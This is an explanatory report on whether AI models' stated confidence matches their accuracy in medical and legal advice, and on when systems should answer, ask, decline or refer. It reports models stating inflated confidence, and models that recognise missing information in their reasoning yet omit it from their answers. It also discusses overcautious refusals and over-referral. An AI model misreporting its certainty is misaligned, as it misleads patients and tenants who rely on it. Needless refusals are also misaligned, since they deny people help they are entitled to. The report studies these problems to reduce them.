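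Marking the answer and its basis separately also helps a developer find the cause of a failure. If the answer is right but the source doesn't support it, the model may have answered from memory or by luck, and it could get a question on a less familiar rule wrong. If the source is right but the deadline is wrong, the search worked and the error came from the reasoning or from a missing fact that nobody asked for. The tenant's case is of this second kind, so a larger legal database wouldn't help.

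## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

A wrong legal deadline does less harm if it comes with a warning that it may be wrong. A confidence value for each answer could give that warning if it is lower when the answer is more likely to be wrong. How well this works depends on how the developer obtains the value. Even when confidence matches accuracy well on average, it can be seriously misleading on unusual cases.

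### Where a confidence value comes from

The easiest method is to tell the model to end its answer with its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot and adds only a few words per reply. But the percentage is generated text, like the rest of the answer, and can be uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, so users can't rely on such scores to decide which answers to check.

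A developer with access to a model's calculations can read the probability the model assigned to its answer. In a multiple-choice test, the software scales the probabilities of the letters A to D to add up to 100%. These probabilities can differ greatly from the model's stated confidence. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the right option from exam questions, the stated confidence of Meta's Llama 3 averaged 97%, but the probability of its chosen letter averaged 28%, barely above the 25% for a random guess.

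Some companies don't release these probabilities, and the researchers could not get them for GPT-5. They are also hard to interpret in free text, because many sentences can express the same answer. A model may give low probabilities to both "The deadline is 15 October" and "You have until the 15th" even when the date is hardly in doubt. One workaround, called P(True), is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and measure the probability it gives to the word "true".

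When a system scores a list of candidates, the gap between the top two scores can be more informative than the top score about whether the first choice is right. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested this on Exomiser, a tool that ranks genes that might explain a patient's symptoms. Its first choice was right in 13.3% of ultra-rare cases, but in 29.0% of the tenth of those cases with the widest gap. The top score could not be used to select a reliable tenth, because too many cases were tied.

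Another method is to ask the same question ten or twenty times and see how often the answers agree. For free text, the software first groups answers that mean the same thing. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, a simple version of semantic entropy is −Σ*p* ln *p*, which is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread out. If six of ten replies to a tenant give 20 October, three give 15 October and one gives 19 October, the semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten give 20 October, it is zero, however they are worded. Without the grouping, ten differently worded replies would score 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

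Repeated answers cost more, and they measure consistency. A model that gives every tenant the same wrong date has a semantic entropy of zero.

The last method is to train a separate model to predict errors, using cases with known answers. The simplest form, Platt scaling, converts a raw confidence *c* into σ(*ac* + *d*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) and *a* and *d* are learned from those cases. This can correct general overconfidence with little computation. But if nearly all the training cases are ordinary, the correction may not suit unusual ones. Jiang and colleagues found that a related method, designed to keep the error rate below a set limit, exceeded that limit on diseases absent from its training cases.

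### Scoring confidence expressed in words

Users usually don't see a confidence percentage, so a tester also has to score the model's wording. The tester can make the model choose from a fixed list of phrases. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten phrases, each with a range of probabilities, such as 60–70% for "Likely" and 90–100% for "Almost certain". The tester can then score each phrase as the midpoint of its range.

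The scale used to convert confidence labels into percentages affects the result. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) spaces seven labels evenly from 0% for "very low" to 100% for "very high". A wrong answer labelled "very high" therefore gets the worst possible score, whereas "almost certain" on the other scale would count as 95%. A team should fix its scale in advance and check whether another reasonable scale would change the conclusion.

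For ordinary prose, several readers who don't know the right answer can each write down how likely the reply makes its claim sound. "Wait until Monday" should count as high confidence even though it contains no word about certainty. A standard disclaimer should not lower the score. (How users themselves react to confident wording needs a separate test.)

### Four measures

Suppose a test has *N* answers. Each answer has a confidence *f* between 0 and 1 and an outcome *o*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

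Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far confidence is from accuracy at each level of confidence. The tester sorts the answers into bins, usually ten (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), and takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, ignoring its sign. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|

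Here *n* is the number of answers in the bin. ECE can be misleading for small groups. If 100 cases fall into ten bins of ten, the accuracy in each bin will vary by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated model will have a nonzero ECE. For a small group, the difference between the group's average confidence and its accuracy is more reliable.

The Brier score measures how close each confidence value came to the outcome:

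Brier score = Σ(*f* − *o*)² / *N*

A perfect Brier score is 0, and answering "50%" every time scores 0.25. A model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30. But the score depends on both accuracy and calibration, so a model can improve it by getting more answers right while remaining overconfident.

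AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the answers by confidence, so halving every confidence value would leave it unchanged.

The rate of high-confidence errors is the number of wrong answers with confidence at or above a chosen threshold, divided by *N*. It shows how often a user would get a confident error. A model can score well by never stating high confidence, so this rate should be used alongside another measure.

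### A perfect score that hides a 45-point gap

Suppose a model states 90% confidence on each of 1,000 answers. It is right on 855 of 900 ordinary cases (95%) and 45 of 100 unusual ones (45%), or 90% overall. Every answer falls in the same bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

The model is underconfident by 5 points on ordinary cases and overconfident by 45 points on unusual ones. Ordinary cases are nine times as common, so the two differences cancel exactly in the overall average. When a patient has an unusual disease, an answer marked "90%" is more likely to be wrong than right.

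Now suppose that the model gives the same answers but states 95% on the ordinary cases and 45% on the unusual ones:

| Measure | 90% on every answer | 95% on ordinary cases, 45% on unusual ones |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.068 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Errors at 80% confidence or more | 10% | 4.5% |

Accuracy and ECE don't distinguish the two models, although only the second model's confidence gives any warning about unusual cases. The AUROC of 0.50 shows that the first model's confidence is uninformative, but it doesn't show which patients are at risk. To find that out, the team has to measure calibration separately in each case group.

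*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one model had an ECE of only 2.3% on DROP, a reading test, because its confidence values clustered around its average accuracy. Its AUROC was about 0.59, so those values were little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

Jiang and colleagues gave models the recorded findings of 2,000 real patients and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses with a confidence for each. Seven of eight small open models put the right disease first in 33% to 41% of the less rare cases. In ultra-rare cases, none of the eight did so in more than 4.6%, and their confidence was far too high. One of them still ranked its answers well, with an AUROC of 0.90, so a model can rank answers well even when its stated confidence is inflated.

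No confidence method can fix such low accuracy. If a model is right on 46 of 1,000 cases, selecting 100 of them by even a perfect confidence score would give at most 46 correct answers. Larger models did better on ultra-rare diseases, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right in only 22.4% of these cases, compared with 49.5% of cases of less rare diseases.

Choosing groups in advance can also miss unexpected problems. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy in many groups at once. It also proposes searching automatically for badly calibrated regions. A region found this way needs to be tested on new data, as does any group of cases chosen after seeing the results.

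### Medical experiments

Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested five models on 500 medical exam questions in August 2026. In one part of the experiment, they added warnings that information might be incomplete. The strongest warning was that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. The models' average confidence fell by only 1 to 4 points, which the researchers interpret as a failure to take in uncertainty.

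GPT-5 seems to have had little reason to lower its confidence in response to the warnings. They removed nothing from the questions, and accuracy hardly changed. Without a warning, GPT-5 answered 82.8% of the questions correctly, with an average confidence of 80.9%. The warnings may even have helped GPT-4o, whose rate of errors above 80% confidence fell from 18.0% to 13.0%. Mistral 7B, a small open model, was badly overconfident throughout. It was right about half the time, but its average stated confidence was at least 97%.

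The results are more worrying when "insufficient information" replaced the right option. GPT-5's average confidence fell by 12 points, but its accuracy fell by 64. Even if rejecting "insufficient information" was reasonable, choosing a wrong answer so confidently is harder to defend. The share of questions GPT-5 answered wrongly with more than 80% confidence rose from 3.4% to 18.6%.

In Nazzal's pilot, gpt-4.1-nano was overconfident in one group of trials with conflicting evidence, where its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 28 points (72.8% against 44.4%). Over the whole test, its AUROC was a good 0.88 and it was underconfident by about 15 points, so the overall results alone would have suggested a cautious model. Its confidence fell by about 5 points when facts were missing but did not fall detectably when facts conflicted.

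However, the nine trials in that group came from only three vignettes. Even if they were independent, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%, a range that includes 72.8%. The pilot suggests that a larger test of conflicting evidence is worthwhile, but it can't establish that the model is overconfident when evidence conflicts. The newer GPT-5.5 got every diagnosis right on the same vignettes, at an average confidence of 78.6%, so a larger test would also need harder cases.

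Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight open models on questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows. They measured confidence by how closely 20 answers to the same question agreed. All eight models were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points, and larger models were not reliably better. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was right 60.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 94.3%. The main danger of measuring confidence by agreement is that a model can repeat the same wrong answer, as this one often did.

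Semantic entropy did little better than chance on questions with fixed answers, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.61 for the three mid-sized models. It reached 0.67 to 0.75 on open questions, where answers can vary more.

Platt scaling reduced the ECE of these models' stated confidence on open questions from 0.419 to 0.042. It left the AUROC unchanged, because a formula that only stretches or shifts the scale keeps the answers in the same order. To change the order, the researchers trained a model with an extra signal, *h*, based on how the answers differed between the original image and a slightly altered copy:

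new confidence = σ(*ac* + *bh* + *d*)

This raised the AUROC by an average of 5.3 points across the eight models, and training it took only 100 to 200 labelled examples, a practical number for a hospital. But the tests used open models with at most 38 billion parameters, and the labelled questions were the same kind as the test questions. A low ECE after such a correction can also hide the failure in the 90% example, so the team still has to check unusual cases separately.

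### An audit on Indian contract law

Early in 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave 60 contract disputes to three chatbots through their public websites and apps. Each chatbot had to give a verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence from 1 to 10. A wrong verdict at 9 or more counted as a high-confidence error:

| Chatbot | Right verdicts | High-confidence errors |
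|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 of 60 (88.3%) | 4 (6.7%) |
| Perplexity | 46 of 60 (76.7%) | 9 (15.0%) |
| Meta AI | 41 of 60 (68.3%) | 19 (31.7%) |

Meta AI made 19 errors, all with a confidence of 9 or 10, so a user could not have found any of them by looking for lower scores. In one dispute, the law required 30 days' written notice before a buyer could hire someone else and recover the cost, but Perplexity invented a seven-day period.

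The audit is good evidence that such errors occur but weak evidence of how often. The prompt told each chatbot to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict, which discourages expressing doubt, as John and colleagues acknowledge. In one case the law was unsettled, and the marking scheme penalised an answer that treated it as settled. The paper reports no repeated runs and no second marker. With 60 cases, ChatGPT's true rate of such errors on this kind of dispute could be between about 2% and 16%.

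The researchers suggest that the chatbots favour old precedents over a 2018 change in the law, because they did worst on the ten cases about that change. But each chatbot got only one fewer of these right than of the ten cases on damages and contract terms, which mostly test older law. A difference of one case in ten is too small to support the explanation.

### What training does to calibration

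Pre-training tends to produce reasonable probabilities. If a word follows a certain kind of passage 70% of the time, the training penalises predictions above or below 70%. The later training that turns the model into an assistant has different goals.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models on general exam questions before and after this later training. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points, but ECE rose by 13.1 points. Using the chat format added another 2.7 points to ECE. For one model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, ECE rose in total from 4% to 24%.

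The researchers also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have written it. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on the measure, when an answer appeared as the model's own than when the same answer appeared as the user's. A developer can use this by showing the model its answer as if the user had proposed it, before asking for its confidence as a percentage. The method needs no retraining, but a team would have to test it on its own clinical or legal cases.

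One likely cause of overconfidence is the way developers score answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores better on average (0.2 points) than admitting ignorance. Training that rewards only correct final answers creates the same incentive to guess.

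Developers can add a reward for accurate confidence during training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), this improved calibration, including in subjects the training did not cover. But Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, report that earlier methods of this kind still leave models overconfident when questions differ from those in training, as unusual cases often do. They propose also using the model's confidence in its reasoning to correct its confidence in the answer.

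Later training doesn't always leave a model overconfident. In the medical experiments, GPT-5 was slightly underconfident on the ordinary questions, and GPT-5.5 was underconfident by about 21 points on Nazzal's vignettes. A buyer can't infer from a model's age or general ability whether it will be overconfident or underconfident. GPT-5's good calibration on ordinary questions also did not hold when the right option was missing.

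### Are doctors and lawyers better calibrated?

The professionals whose judgement a model might replace can also be poorly calibrated. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (2013), Meyer and colleagues gave 118 physicians four vignettes, two easier and two harder. The physicians were right in 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If 6.4 out of 10 means 64%, they were overconfident by 58 percentage points on the harder cases. The more confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests.

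Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, in *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), asked 481 American lawyers to set a minimum goal for a case headed to trial and estimate their chance of achieving it. The lawyers were overconfident on the whole, and those with more experience were no better calibrated. Asking some of them to list reasons they might fall short didn't improve their calibration either.

Neither study gave the same cases to a language model, so the studies can't show whether people or models are better calibrated. Predicting the result of a trial is also a different task from stating the law correctly. But the results undermine a plan in which professionals check only the answers they doubt, because their confidence may not fall much on the cases where it should.

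### Does the percentage come from the prompt?

Critics argue that a model's stated confidence reflects the wording of the request more than what the model has learned about the question. There is good evidence that wording matters. Nazzal found that naming the two diagnoses instead of labelling them A and B lowered average confidence by about 3 points. Presenting an answer as the user's had a much larger effect. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the tone of a prompt can raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the model's internal probabilities. Asking a model to check its own answer is not a general solution, because *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) finds that the value of self-checking depends on the task, the model and the prompt.

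Other experiments suggest that the percentage a model gives depends only partly on how the request is worded. In *Look It Up* (2025), researchers used two wordings to ask GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence on 100 questions, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found stated confidence fairly stable when the request changed, though less so in models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

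Studies of models' internal calculations provide more direct evidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a confidence signal forms while the model is producing its answer, before anyone requests a rating, and contains information beyond the token probabilities. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that the components that inflated one small model's stated confidence stayed largely the same under three other wordings of the request. This suggests that the stated confidence doesn't come from the prompt alone, and that rewording the prompt won't remove the inflation.

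These findings are compatible, because a correlation measures whether scores move together, not how high they are. Suppose one prompt produces confidences of 60%, 70% and 80% on three answers, and another produces 75%, 85% and 95% on the same answers. The correlation is perfect and the AUROC is the same, but average confidence has risen by 15 points with no change in accuracy. The model can largely determine which answers get higher confidence, while the prompt raises or lowers confidence overall. A team that measures calibration with one prompt therefore has to measure it again, in every case group, whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

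## Deciding when the system should ask, decline or refer

Confidence values protect users only if the system acts on them. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) lists what a legal-advice system can do besides answering in full. It can give only the part of the answer that the law supports, ask for a missing fact, warn the user, correct a false premise, or decline to answer (abstention). A system can also refer the case to a qualified person or an emergency service. The best choice depends on how likely an answer is to be correct and how much harm a wrong one would do.

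### The threshold for answering

Suppose a referral costs 1, a wrong answer costs *k*, and a right answer costs nothing. If the system's chance of being right is *p*, answering costs (1 − *p*) × *k* on average. That is less than the cost of a referral when

*p* > 1 − 1/*k*

If a wrong answer is 10 times as bad as a needless referral, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 98%. (If a referral costs something only when the answer would have been right, the threshold is *k*/(*k* + 1), or 91% for *k* = 10, so the difference is small.)

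Demir (2026) knows of no measured value of *k* for legal research and argues in *Commit or Abstain?*, a study of legal citations, that the lawyer or firm should choose it, not the vendor. The right value also varies within one service, because a threshold that suits questions about sore throats will let through too many wrong answers about chest pain.

The rule fails when the confidence value is wrong. Suppose *k* is 10 and a system outputs 95% confidence for each of 1,000 cases. It is right in 97% of the 900 ordinary cases but only 60% of the 100 unusual ones. Because 95% is above the threshold, it answers every time. In an unusual case, the expected loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4 from answering and 1 from referring. The total expected loss is 670, and referring the unusual cases would reduce it to 370. A check of average calibration would show only a small error, because overall accuracy is 93.3%,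 close to the stated 95%.

A team can instead refer every case in a group for which the model's measured accuracy is below the threshold, regardless of the model's stated confidence. This works if the system can identify those cases. It can ask whether a patient is pregnant or which city a tenant lives in, but a patient with an atypical heart attack doesn't know to mention it.

### Why models guess

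Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace much of the problem to benchmarks that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other could give partial credit.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" predicts which facts a model will get wrong after pre-training. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A small town's rent ordinance may also appear too rarely for a model to learn it reliably. The proof covers a simplified setting, and later training can teach the model to decline to answer.

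As a remedy, they propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in each test question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) This is the same rule as the threshold above. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer scores 10 points less than a right one and "I don't know" scores 1 point less, so *k* is 10.

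The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), shows how scoring can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. GPT-5-mini did better when the questions stated how the test would score errors and refusals.

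The argument proves that guessing raises a model's score on most tests, but it doesn't show how much of a deployed model's guessing comes from those tests. GPT-5-mini declined often even though ordinary scoring penalises declining, so developers can evidently resist the incentive. A buyer should ask a vendor for the shares of wrong answers and refusals, because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between them.

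### Models that find a gap and answer anyway

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of an unanswerable question. A vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog, and the owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. The researchers tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix unanswerable questions with answerable ones. They counted any reply that withheld a definite answer, including a request for more information, as an abstention.

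How often models declined varied widely between datasets, from almost every time on one set of questions with no known answer to almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing facts. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. A language model graded the replies and was right 88% of the time on a hand-marked sample, so small differences between models mean little.

Researchers compared two open reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that training to reason at length made them decline less often, by 24% on average. The drop occurred even in mathematics, where the training had raised accuracy. The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. Two open models from early 2025 are a narrow basis for judging current products, and results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed when the researchers varied its reasoning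 effort. A system prompt that described when not to answer increased abstention without causing many more needless refusals.

Later work supports the finding that models can recognise that information is missing and still answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the tested models declined only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. Training on such questions raised the rate for one Qwen3 model from 21.1% to 63.6%. After training, the model recognised in its reasoning that information was missing in 77.8% of the questions, so it still answered at least 14% of them despite recognising the problem.

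They then trained models to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it isn't. The models gained a point for declining an unanswerable question and lost a point for declining an answerable one, which discourages blanket refusal. They then declined almost every time they identified a gap. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding efficient reasoning also helps. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to decline with a fixed phrase that software can detect. A clinic could use such a phrase to trigger a referral automatically.

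This kind of training can't help when the model doesn't identify that information is missing. A maths problem with a deleted number looks incomplete, but a history of fever and aching muscles that leaves out a trip to West Africa seems complete. A team should therefore test a trained model on cases from its own field with facts missing, and check how often it declines questions it could have answered.

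### When the right authority is missing

Demir tested models on a situation familiar to lawyers, in which a search returns several plausible cases but not the right one. He used CaseHOLD, a set of excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites a case with its holding (what the case decided) removed, and the model has to choose the right holding from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings is right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, he also replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, making the sixth option correct.

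Six of the ten models were ordinary language models. The other four were decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The first decision model, TypeSafe's Jev, appeared in September 2026.

| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Declined when one was right |
|---|---|---|
| *Decision models* | | |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% |
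| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| *Language models* | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

On the original five-option test, pplx-decider and Gemini both scored about 88%, and pplx-decider cost about 1/55 as much. Despite its high score, pplx-decider chose a wrong holding more than half the time when the right one was missing.

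Jev was the most cautious model, but it would not necessarily put fewer wrong citations into a brief. Demir's percentages imply that Jev chose a wrong holding in about 13% of the items that had a right one, against 10% for Gemini. If the right holding were missing from only 5% of a firm's searches, Jev would produce about 135 wrong citations in 1,000 searches and Gemini about 114. Jev would also decline about 250 searches that had a right holding, and Gemini about 40.

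Decision models have the advantage that a firm can choose its own threshold, because their probability for "none of these" separated the two kinds of item fairly well (AUROC 0.73 to 0.89). Language models can also state a confidence, but in a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence averaged 91% when it chose a holding and none was right, just above the threshold for *k* = 10. Declining whenever its confidence was below 90% still removed many of its wrong choices, though Demir notes that a firm would need items with known answers to find a good cutoff.

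Demir also tried accepting an answer only when two models agreed and sending the rest to a person. On the 3,720 items he had not used to tune thresholds, Gemini alone gave a wrong citation 18.4% of the time. Requiring pplx-decider to agree cut this to 9.4%, for about 1% more in running costs. But it also increased the share of items sent for review even though the right holding was available, from 3.0% to 12.7%.

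Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on *k*. Demir's total cost is *k* times the wrong citations plus the needless reviews. For every 100 items, that gives:

| Cost of a wrong citation (*k*) | Gemini alone | Gemini and pplx-decider agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 22 |
| 5 | 95 | 60 |
| 10 | 187 | 107 |

Requiring two models to agree becomes worthwhile once a wrong citation is considered slightly worse than one needless review. At *k* = 10, stricter policies did even better, but for most pairs of models the best policy sent more than half of the items to a person. Wrong citations then fell to about 2% or less, although a firm that has to review half the output will save much less time.

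Requiring two models to agree does not catch a mistake that both make. About half of Gemini's wrong citations passed this check because pplx-decider had chosen the same holding. In one of Demir's examples, all six language models chose the same wrong holding, while three of the four decision models declined. Shared errors are a particular danger in unusual cases because models trained on similar text will tend to favour the same common answer. A different kind of model is therefore a better check on a chatbot than another chatbot.

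Asking one model twice is simpler. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models each answer every SimpleQA question twice and decline if their two answers were inconsistent. The models made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers.

All the items in Demir's test concern US case law, and most of the language models were small, fast versions running with little reasoning. The test also covers only one way an authority can be missing, leaving out, for example, a case that looks right but that a later court has overruled. Memory of famous cases doesn't explain the results, because replacing the names and citations with fictitious ones lowered accuracy on the original task by at most 5.7 points.

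Many firms can't send client material to an outside service, so Demir trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, to copy Jev's probabilities. The copy was as accurate as Jev, but it also declined nearly a quarter of the answerable items.

### Questions and searches

Agreement between models can't supply a missing fact, but the user often can if asked. Suppose the tenant's deadline is 15 October if the landlord handed over the notice and 20 October if it came by post, and 70% of such notices come by post. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of *k* = 10 and a referral as a loss of 1, answering "20 October" has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3. If asking how the notice arrived counts as a loss of 0.1 for the tenant's time and effort, and the system's answer is then right 98% of the time, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.3, which is lower than for answering immediately or referring.

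A question is worth asking only if the reply could change the advice. Someone with crushing chest pain should not have to answer six questions before the system tells them to call an ambulance. Questions also don't help when the user doesn't know the answer or gets it wrong, or when the model lacks the relevant medical or legal knowledge.

Retrieval is the better remedy for missing knowledge, such as the text of a little-documented ordinance. Even an empty result is useful, because finding nothing from the tenant's city is a concrete reason to refer the tenant. But as Kalai and colleagues point out, training that rewards guessing still rewards it when a search fails. Legal research tools with retrieval still made many errors in earlier tests.

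A search can also find a real rule that doesn't apply. In an example from Taranukhin and Shwartz, someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The rule gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases, but its next part gives 60 when a federal agency is a party. A user who believes the shorter deadline applies may give up on day 40, with 20 days left. If the user had written only "I lost a federal case", the system would have to ask who the other party was to determine which deadline applies.

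### Fixed rules for known dangers

For some dangers, a team can take the decision away from the model. Software can look for red flags, such as chest pain that spreads to the arm, and show emergency advice regardless of the model's confidence. Such a rule gives the same result every time, and a clinician can read and correct it. In law, an equivalent rule would stop the system from giving any deadline until it has the date and manner of delivery. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a similar rule for scoring, under which an answer that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law gets no credit for its choice of response.

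Fixed rules work least well on atypical cases. A rule about chest pain misses the patient whose heart attack causes only nausea and an aching jaw. Extending the rule to everyone with nausea would catch that patient, but if 5 of every 10,000 people who report nausea are having a heart attack, it would also send the other 9,995 to hospital. That is worthwhile only if a missed heart attack is at least about 2,000 times as bad as a needless visit. A better rule might have the system ask everyone with nausea about jaw pain, sweating and breathlessness, and send only those with a worrying answer to hospital.

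### A set of answers instead of one

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The team first collects cases with known answers and records the model's confidence in the right answer to each. With 99 cases, it finds the confidence level that 90 of them reach. For a new case, the set includes every answer whose confidence reaches that level. The new case is equally likely to take any place when all 100 cases are ranked by the model's confidence in the right answer, so the right answer has a 90% chance of being in the set.

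Suppose the cutoff is 12%, and the model gives 20 October a confidence of 55%, 15 October 30%, and every other date less than 5%. The set contains two dates, so the system should ask how the notice arrived. The system could answer if the set contained only one date, and should probably refer the tenant to an adviser if the set contained ten.

The method doesn't need calibrated confidence values, but its guarantee is an average over all cases. If the set contains the right answer in 94% of 900 ordinary cases and 54% of 100 unusual ones, the overall rate is 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds even though the set misses the right answer in nearly half of the unusual cases.

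A team can calculate a separate cutoff for each case group, but a 99% guarantee requires at least 99 cases with known answers in each group. With fewer, the method has to include every possible answer, which makes the result useless. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set the cutoff, so it offers little assurance for a disease that was not among them. The method works best with a fixed list of answers, and it cannot return the right legal holding if the list omits it.

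### The cost of caution

Each of these remedies can make a system refer more often, and a team under pressure after a serious error will be tempted to have it refer nearly everyone. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health's advice was already more often too urgent than not urgent enough. A needless emergency visit can mean a lost night and, in the United States, a large bill. It also lengthens the wait for people who are seriously ill.

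The threshold formula assumes that a referral leads to help, but many people ask a chatbot because they can't get an appointment or afford a lawyer. Suppose only 30% of referred tenants reach an adviser, and each of the others suffers an extra loss of 4 from being left with no answer. The average loss from a referral is then 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.8, so with *k* = 10, the threshold for answering falls from 90% to 62%. At the 60% accuracy in the earlier example, the average loss from answering is 4, so the two options are almost equally bad.

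The system should offer such a tenant more than a guess or a refusal. It could still give the earliest possible deadline and the number of an advice line. Taranukhin and Shwartz make a similar point about broad refusals, which avoid unsupported claims but withhold procedural information that the law does support. A referral should go to a service that is open and takes such cases, so the team needs to find out how many people get through.

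Warnings are less burdensome than referrals, but they lose their value when they appear too often. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. One version of a system warns on 60 answers, including 30 of the wrong ones. A more cautious version warns on 500 answers, including 45 of the wrong ones. Users of the first version find an error in about half the answers they check, so they have good reason to keep checking. In the second version, 91% of the warnings are needless. If its users check only a quarter of them, they will catch about 11 errors, compared with 30 for users who check every warning in the first version.

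## Testing with the people who will use or check the system

A warning or a correct answer helps a tenant or patient only if they notice it and act on it. They also have to give the model the relevant facts. A test that gives the model a complete case and grades its answer doesn't measure any of these steps, so a model can score far higher on its own than people do when they use it.

### What gets lost between a person and a chatbot

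Bean, Payne and colleagues measured the loss in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday complaints and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Then 1,298 adults in the UK played the patient in one or two scenarios each. They chose a level of care and named the medical conditions that influenced their choice.

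The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and they mostly used a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Each group supplied 600 answers.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
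|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People with one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | at most about 48% | no significant difference from people with a model |

The 48% is an estimate. The paper reports that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model, and applying that ratio to the odds for 34.5% gives 48%. About 43% of all answers on the level of care were right, and people in every group tended to choose care that was not urgent enough.

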